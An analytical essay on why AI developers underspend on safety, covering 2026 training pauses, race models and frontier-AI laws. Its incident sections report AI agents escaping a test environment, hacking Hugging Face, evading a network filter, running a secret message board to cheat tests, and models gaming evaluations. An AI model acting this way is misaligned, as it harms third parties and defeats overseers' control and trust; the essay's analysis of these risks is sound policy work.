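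The $2.6 billion overstates the cost to society. If Anthropic's model is late, many customers will buy from OpenAI or Google, whose gain offsets much of Anthropic's loss. Society loses only what those customers would have gained from having the better model sooner. Ford and GM could ignore part of the harm their cheaper choice caused. An AI developer may do that too, and it also loses more from caution than society does.

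The benefit of a delay is much harder to estimate. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, wrote in September that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. If the danger is anywhere near that large, almost any useful delay is worth its cost. Reducing the chance by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, worth about $114 billion at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million each. Critics quoted in the same article say such warnings overstate the risks. If they are right, the benefit would be mostly fewer break-ins and frauds, which might not cover the $2.6 billion cost. As with HSE's chemical plant, the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

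### Shorter tests

AI developers' cheaper choices are easier to find than their reasons for making them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess some new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

The newspaper's sources, who were close to the work, alleged that competition had led OpenAI to rush its testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was satisfied with the balance between speed and thoroughness. Both explanations could be true, since a firm under pressure to release a model has a strong reason to automate its tests.

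Anthropic warns in its prospectus that new models could develop so quickly that the company may not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### A pledge with a new condition

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what anyone else did. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would delay a dangerous model only while it had a significant lead over its competitors.

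Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the motive to Time magazine, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That could be right, but a company that only wanted to avoid losing business would make the same argument. The change saved Anthropic no money at the time, because it was not pausing, but it removed an obligation that could have become extremely expensive.

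In September Anthropic made a different promise, to give outside evaluators access like its own employees have, and OpenAI then made the same promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but says the companies have not fully kept it. He attributes this to their need to protect trade secrets, which makes such access costly and awkward. This is one critic's reading, and Anthropic has at least begun working with outside evaluators.

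### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computers it believed were cut off from the internet. The agents found a way out, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. More than 1,200 agents had been running, and investigators agree that OpenAI lost control of several groups of them for weeks. The agents also set up a secret message board to share ways of cheating on the tests.

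At first nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI could evidently have afforded better monitoring, because it introduced the system with the 20% overhead the following month. Cost and haste are both plausible reasons it didn't do so sooner, but they are inferences. No public document shows anyone at the company rejecting such a system earlier because of its price, the way GM's managers rejected the 90-cent switch. The evidence for haste is circumstantial. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed paperwork for a stock-market listing in June, and both were racing to build AI that could speed up their own research. But most safety researchers had thought they had years to prepare for a loss of control,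 so OpenAI may instead have misjudged the danger, as Boeing did when it graded a failure of MCAS as major.

Other developers made similar mistakes. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. It and Irregular, a start-up that ran tests for it, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. A week later Meta disclosed a break-in by its own model while Irregular was testing it. Relying on one contractor can create a common-cause failure, as in a car's sensors, because one error in its test setup can expose several developers at once. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

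None of this proves that the developers were saving money, and haste is a more plausible reason for skipping the checks. Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet is cheap compared with training a model, but careful checks take up the time of people with other urgent work. Anthropic already had the records of its 141,000 runs and could have examined them before another company's accident prompted it to.

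### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company was shifting resources towards safety after one of its models had escaped a test environment. OpenAI also slowed down because its tests of Astra, then unreleased, gave such strong results on 7 August that it could not rule out its own "critical" level of risk for cyberattacks.

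The interruption was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two of the incidents reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause may therefore have been under way when the company said it did not need to slow down.

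OpenAI stopped work again in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. At the end of the month it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already paid to train the new model, and halting its release cost the company whatever the model would have earned beyond existing sales of Astra.

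Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, defended the September pause two months later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said it had come at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but gave no figure. They also said OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

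Anthropic announced its own delay on the same day, 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the aim was to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights", as quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Anthropic is using the time to move staff and set up computing systems that protect the weights better. It will extend the pause if it is not satisfied by January.

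Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The company can still use the previous model, so it loses only the new model's advantage over the old one for two weeks.

Amodei wants a law that would require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would be much more burdensome at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released one major model on 22 September and updated two others on 9 November, 48 days apart. If the law covered releases like these, a 60-day wait would leave researchers always using a model at least one release old.

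### Before or after harm

| Cost accepted | Length | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its first Claude | About six months | No known harm |
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model | February to June 2026 | No public incident |
| OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
| Anthropic paused some training | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
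| OpenAI paused its most capable models | From late September 2026 | An agent that got past a network filter |
| OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release dropped | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining | At least six weeks | No single incident, according to Amodei |

Anthropic's decisions to hold back two models are the clearest examples of a developer making a sacrifice before any harm occurred. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had a version of Claude ready just before ChatGPT appeared, but held it back because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thinks this had "real commercial consequences", which is plausible because ChatGPT became the best-known product in the industry. He wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos.

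Most of the other decisions followed an incident. It is less clear whether Anthropic's six-week training delay did. In the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that no specific incident caused it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". But the company decided on the delay after a summer of break-ins, when former employees and campaigners were publicly accusing it of recklessness.

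The developers still acted sooner than the carmakers and Boeing did. Ford recalled the Pinto years after people had burned to death in it, and Boeing kept the MAX flying after the first crash. The AI developers stopped work within weeks of learning about break-ins that caused no reported deaths and little harm compared with the disasters they say they fear.

Outsiders have to trust the companies about much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic had already disclosed part of the six-week delay in its October prospectus, where it told investors that it had "recently" put off training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. That passage is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and penalties.

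Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the announcement. Investors had known about a delay for a month. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic's AI had found a way to defeat encryption. The rise is therefore not proof that investors consider safety free or even profitable. At least the announcement did not cause a crash that would deter other companies from doing the same.

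### How long the companies can keep paying

Anthropic can afford a pause of this length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand in October and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. (Its reported loss of about $80 billion came mostly from an accounting adjustment as its stock rose.) A November share sale raised another $81 billion. Even if a six-week delay cost $2.6 billion a quarter for two years, the total would be about $21 billion.

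Anthropic's market position is more fragile than its finances. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. The research institute Epoch AI puts the gap between closed models like Claude and the best open models, which anyone can download, at about four months. Six weeks is about a third of that gap. Open models are often much cheaper, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

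AI companies paused more than once in 2026 despite financial pressure to move quickly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports critics' view that this pressure will always lead companies to favour speed, because the industry expects to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years and has to earn it back. The pauses show that "always" is too strong, but most of those whose length is known lasted only weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released major models between pauses.

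Anthropic's own plans also limit how far it can slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company intends to use AI to speed up its own development, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, each week of delay loses about twice as much progress as it would have a year earlier.

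In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards good practice, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. He calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

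According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays", and Anthropic faces pressure to meet both Wall Street's expectations and its own safety standards. The company has both loosened and tightened its voluntary commitments this year. In February it made its pledge to pause conditional on having a lead. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, and in November it slowed down alone, for a period it can end when it chooses.

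Companies can probably keep accepting delays of a few weeks, because they can still be among the leaders afterwards. But if a safety problem took a year to solve, Anthropic would lose its lead long before it finished, and the policy it adopted in February would then no longer require it to wait.

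## Whether competition makes AI developers spend too little on safety

When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, it argued that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. OpenAI complained that it was bearing the burden of restraint without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same. Both arguments serve the companies' interests, but they also describe a familiar problem in economics. Competition may lead each developer to spend less on safety than it would like every developer, itself included, to spend. Whether this happens depends on who bears the loss from an accident and how much business a careful developer gives up.

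### Two developers in one market

Suppose developers A and B share a market worth $20 billion a year in profit. Each can test its next model fully or skimp. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skimps, it releases its model first and takes $4 billion of its rival's profit. Skimping also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident hurts both companies because customers and governments lose trust in the whole industry. In this example, each developer that skimps costs itself an expected $2 billion and its rival another $2 billion.

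| Profit in billions of dollars a year | B tests fully | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A skimps | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 billion more by skimping, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skimp and earn $6 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or misjudges the risk.

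The result depends on several assumptions. Skimping must take more profit from the rival ($4 billion) than it costs the developer that skimps ($2 billion). If that developer expected to lose $5 billion from skimping, both would test fully without any rule. Customers must also be unable to recognise a well-tested model, or unwilling to prefer it, because otherwise skimping would win less business. The two companies must be unable to make an agreement and check that the other keeps it. They must also choose only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and could respond to a rival's skimping by skimping on their next release. That threat can keep both careful, but only if each can see what the other did.

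Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They argued that competition pushes companies or countries to give up safety for speed, as Tan (2026) recounts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

### A disaster that hits everyone

Tan argues that even a very large danger does not stop the race if the disaster would ruin everyone, whereas the $5 billion loss in the example does. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy an AI that can do all human intellectual work. The winner takes nearly everything, and a player that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival's system goes wrong. The harm from the disaster therefore cancels out when each player compares deploying with waiting. A worse disaster does not make anyone wait, but it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy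 despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion, finding that restraint can be stable if the cost of the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. A change to the two-developer example shows how both conclusions can hold. Suppose skimping by one developer costs each company an expected $5 billion, while skimping by both costs each an expected $6 billion, because a disaster that has already happened cannot be made much worse. If B tests fully, A earns $10 billion by doing the same and $9 billion by skimping. If B skimps, A earns $1 billion by testing and $4 billion by skimping. Each developer's best choice is now to match the other. Abraham and colleagues consider players who have not started racing, while Tan's players assume the rival is already going ahead.

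Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow developers down. The pauses after the break-ins of 2026 are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, though they did not end the race.

### A race between paired players

Models like these assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

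In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. At the end, a winner who had always chosen unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

| Highest risk of losing everything | Expected points each if both always choose safe | Expected points each if both always choose unsafe | How often players chose unsafe, from round 2 |
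|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, players would have done much better if both had always chosen safe, yet they chose unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, but any found this way are weaker evidence because some pattern will often appear by chance.

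The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If an opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, the odds that a player would choose it rose by roughly 80% to 140%, depending on the statistical model. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65% to 70%.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This estimate comes from the most detailed of four regressions that include race position, and the effect is statistically significant only in that one. In the two simplest, which average over all situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe, but the difference was not significant.

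The experiment also cannot show that competition makes companies less safe, because it had no comparison group without rivals. Players' unsafe choices risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident can hurt rivals and strangers. Companies also have far more than £2 at stake, and their regulators, customers and safety staff may resist a bad decision. Imitation is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies. It could also spread good practice, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators better access.

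### A provider and the firms it supplies

Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. When this happens, the agency loses money or reputation, but the provider does not. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add their own safety training before competing for customers.

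Firms in this model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm that makes fewer costly mistakes can expand and take business from its rivals, and it counts the full gain even though part of it comes at their expense. With five firms whose products are partly interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one firm's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry.

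The spending is excessive only when judged by industry profit. If buyers' gains also count, each of the same five firms spends slightly less than would be best. Tsoy's main results also leave out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, and including it could make the best level of spending even higher.

The provider may spend too little even by the industry's own standard. Suppose it serves ten firms, and more safety training would save each of them $1 million, or $10 million in total. If the provider can bargain for only half of each firm's gain, it expects to receive $5 million, so it won't do training that costs $7 million. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider more, but each negotiates separately and has little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to its competitors.

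A regulator can correct this with a required minimum, which raises safety investment if it exceeds what the market already provides. If the rule makes the provider do more, firms may do less, but the total does not fall. The rule also reduces profits, and if it is too strict, firms may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market. A subsidy for the provider's safety training would avoid that, at the taxpayer's expense. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider would not change safety investment, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees.

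Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that a weak safety rule can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler model, which has one provider and one firm and does not directly represent competition or bargaining. A weak rule could reduce investment by letting the provider leave safety work to the firm. Suppose the provider does 6 units of safety work and the firm adds 2, for a total of 8. A new rule then requires the firm's product to reach 7. The provider might cut its own work to 3, knowing that the firm must now add 4, and total safety work would fall to 7. The risk in this case is a minimum set too low, while in Tsoy's model it is a minimum set too high.

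Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors that become predictably rarer as developers add training data. It excludes catastrophes, where a firm has no steady series of small accidents to learn from and cannot expect to stay in business after a large one.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, directly models catastrophe in a race among three developers. They start with AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and race to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If any of them causes a catastrophe on the way, such as a loss of human control over AI, all three lose everything. If there is no catastrophe, the first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize.

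Apart from ordinary impatience, a developer in this model hurries because it wants the prize and because it bears only a third of the loss its speed may cause. The other two developers bear the rest. Gan compares the race with a rule that sets one pace for all three to maximise their combined payoff.

| | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
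| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Speed affects the prize, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | About 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

(Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months.)

The share of the extra speed that comes from competing for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize for speed first closes 73% of the 51-month gap between the race and the common rule, but removing it when developers already count all the danger from their own research closes 63%. For the chance of catastrophe, the corresponding shares are 91% and 39%, which Gan averages to about 65%. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

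These figures follow from assumptions, and Gan describes them as a scenario rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing into making AI more capable, and then set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that share. Impatience and the shared danger could account for only a little of that haste, so the rest had to come from the contest. If real developers hurry because they think the danger is small, the model would wrongly attribute much of their speed to rivalry.

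Increasing the number of developers from two to four also shortens the race from about 28 months to about 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. Gan also finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because the others slow down only partly.

Requiring more safety work helps less than it first appears to, because developers respond by racing harder. Developers in Gan's model normally spend 5% of their computing on safety. Raising this to 25% for all of them lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but they also increase the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing for customers. They can accept this because they earn nothing from customers until the race ends. Real companies need that revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up, though a smaller response is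 plausible.

### Taking computing from customers or from research

A developer required to do more safety research has to take the computing from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), compares taking it from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. Before any change, 45% of a developer's computing goes to serving customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research.

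If developers take computing for safety research away from customers, service gets worse but new models arrive on the same dates. If they take it from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each more powerful model arrives, but the world is also exposed to existing models for longer. Customers wait longer for better models, and for the computing that will become available when capability research is finished.

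That final release of computing largely determines which source is cheaper. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of the computing, finishing sooner is worth a lot to them, so it costs less to take the extra safety computing from their current service. Below that threshold, some should also come from capability research. If all the computing released by research could serve customers immediately, their share would rise to 95%. If none of it could, perhaps because the company had built it for training, their share would stay at 45%. The cheaper source therefore depends on how easily a developer can switch its research computers to serving customers.

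It also depends on how the developer currently divides its computing. Gan calculates that capability research is the cheaper source for a company that devotes more than about 64% of its computing to research, even if customers could use everything it released. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers.

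In the main scenario, a regulator allows customers to lose about two months' worth of services, and more of the safety work is done early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the lower starting figure is right. Also allowing cuts to capability research reduces the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan calibrated the model to the same worked example by the AI Futures Project, so a developer could not use the percentages to set its budget.

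### Where market incentives are enough

Customers can push a developer to spend on safety when a fault hurts them soon after they buy and they can tell whose model caused it. A firm whose chatbot misleads its clients will hear complaints and can switch suppliers. In the two-developer example, skimping then wins little business, and the developer that skimps bears most of the loss. Developers may still provide too little safety if they cannot charge for its full benefit, but the shortfall is limited, and a modest minimum standard or a subsidy can correct it.

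Buyers cannot reward safety that they have no way to judge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If the developer's own tests can miss a dangerous ability, a customer comparing two models has little evidence of which is safer. Companies can publish safety plans instead, and 12 published or updated one in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary. A voluntary plan changes the outcome in the two-developer example only if it makes skimping on safety less profitable or lets each company check on the other.

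The market also fails when the loss falls on third parties or on the whole industry. For example, a test led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A loss of control over AI would have all of these features, and customers could not switch to another supplier afterwards. For such dangers, competition gives developers a reason to spend too little on safety, and a rule that bound only one developer would mostly move business to the others.

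Regulators have no better measurements than customers do, so they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

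## What AI laws require, and what liability and insurance could do instead

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is, and the laws mostly require developers to write safety plans, follow them and report what goes wrong. The largest American companies have also signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

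| Rule | Main duties | Kind of rule | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Process and disclosure | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | Process and disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
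| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Process and disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only if the developer has not filed a form and paid a fee |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | Process and disclosure | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, through a request backed by fines |
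| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Process, voluntary | None | No |

None of these is a design standard or a performance standard. No law specifies which safeguard a developer must use, how much computing it must devote to safety, or how likely a disaster can become before the developer must stop.

The European law goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Under a code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance, each developer sets its own limit and commits to staying within it. However, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was about $33 billion,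 would be about $1 billion.

The three American laws are very similar. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes them as a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models nationwide.

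### A plan the company writes for itself

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how they decide that a model has dangerous abilities, judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and protect the model's weights. Each company chooses its own thresholds. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but the company can change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February, which made its pledge to pause conditional on having a lead, would therefore need only an explanation.

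This arrangement rewards companies for promising little. A developer risks a fine if it promises to stop training when a test goes badly and then carries on, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that companies will give the state one document and follow another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that lawyers want precise commitments in the document the state can enforce and are content to put ambitions elsewhere. SB 53 does let the state punish materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

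The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. California legislators considered a maximum of $10 million before lowering it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing used for training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives that bill's maximum as 10% of the cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which would be $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion training run.

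Legislators also gave up stronger duties. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. A draft of SB 53 required them from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban. The ban would have been the closest thing in American law to a limit on risk, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

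### Whether the 2026 break-ins would count

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm: injury or death caused by stolen or altered weights, injury or death caused by a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

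The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so probably only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's agents set up a secret message board, and the company was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. The state could argue that this counts, but OpenAI could answer that agents trying to cheat on a test do not show that a catastrophe has become more likely. Anthropic's three break-ins came from test systems left online by mistake and probably fall outside the definition unless the models also deceived the company.

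This gap was at least partly deliberate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment to the bill that limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. But near misses are the best evidence available before a first disaster, and these laws let companies choose whether to disclose many of them.

Illinois and New York give AI developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days from discovery, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois deadline is harder to avoid than the five-day deadline that failed with GM's ignition switch. GM could delay its deadline by not deciding that the switch was a safety defect, but an AI developer in Illinois could not delay that way, because the clock starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened.

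The public will learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and, starting in January 2027, will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. If a company later harms someone else, that person could not use the summary as evidence.

SB 53 may achieve more by protecting employees. Some of Boeing's FAA representatives had worried about the consequences of speaking up. Under SB 53, if a safety employee reports a serious danger and then suffers retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee monthly on their response. But the new protection covers only people whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem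 has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### What an Illinois auditor can find

The other two states have no equivalent to the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must each year hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

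The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. If a company writes a weak plan and follows it, the auditor has to report that it complied. An audit would have caught the internet connection in Anthropic's test systems only if Anthropic had promised in its plan to check for one, or if the auditor had noticed the weakness while reviewing internal controls, which the law also requires.

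The company also picks the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could have avoided this by assigning auditors itself. A milder California bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct.

Even so, an outsider will read a developer's internal records every year and sign a public report on them. Nobody outside GM had that access while its engineers were discussing the switch.

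### The accord and the missing federal law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories cannot be sued or fined for breaking it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. In early December, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) noted that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on slowing down.

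The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small agency that President Biden created in 2023, tests models that companies choose to submit. President Trump has rejected the need for new rules and called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

Congress could also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Amodei opposed the moratorium and wants any federal safety law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models, but would accept federal rules that replace state ones on issues like deepfakes and content labels.

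Illinois will let companies comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law is at least as strict, including on outside audits, and California will do the same for incident reports. A strict enough federal law could therefore give companies a single set of rules without overriding state laws, but a weaker one would have to override them. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Democratic victories in the November elections have made a federal safety law more likely.

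### The calls for compulsory testing

Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, decided that transparency was no longer enough, citing the effect of the company's Mythos model on computer security, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for mandatory tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

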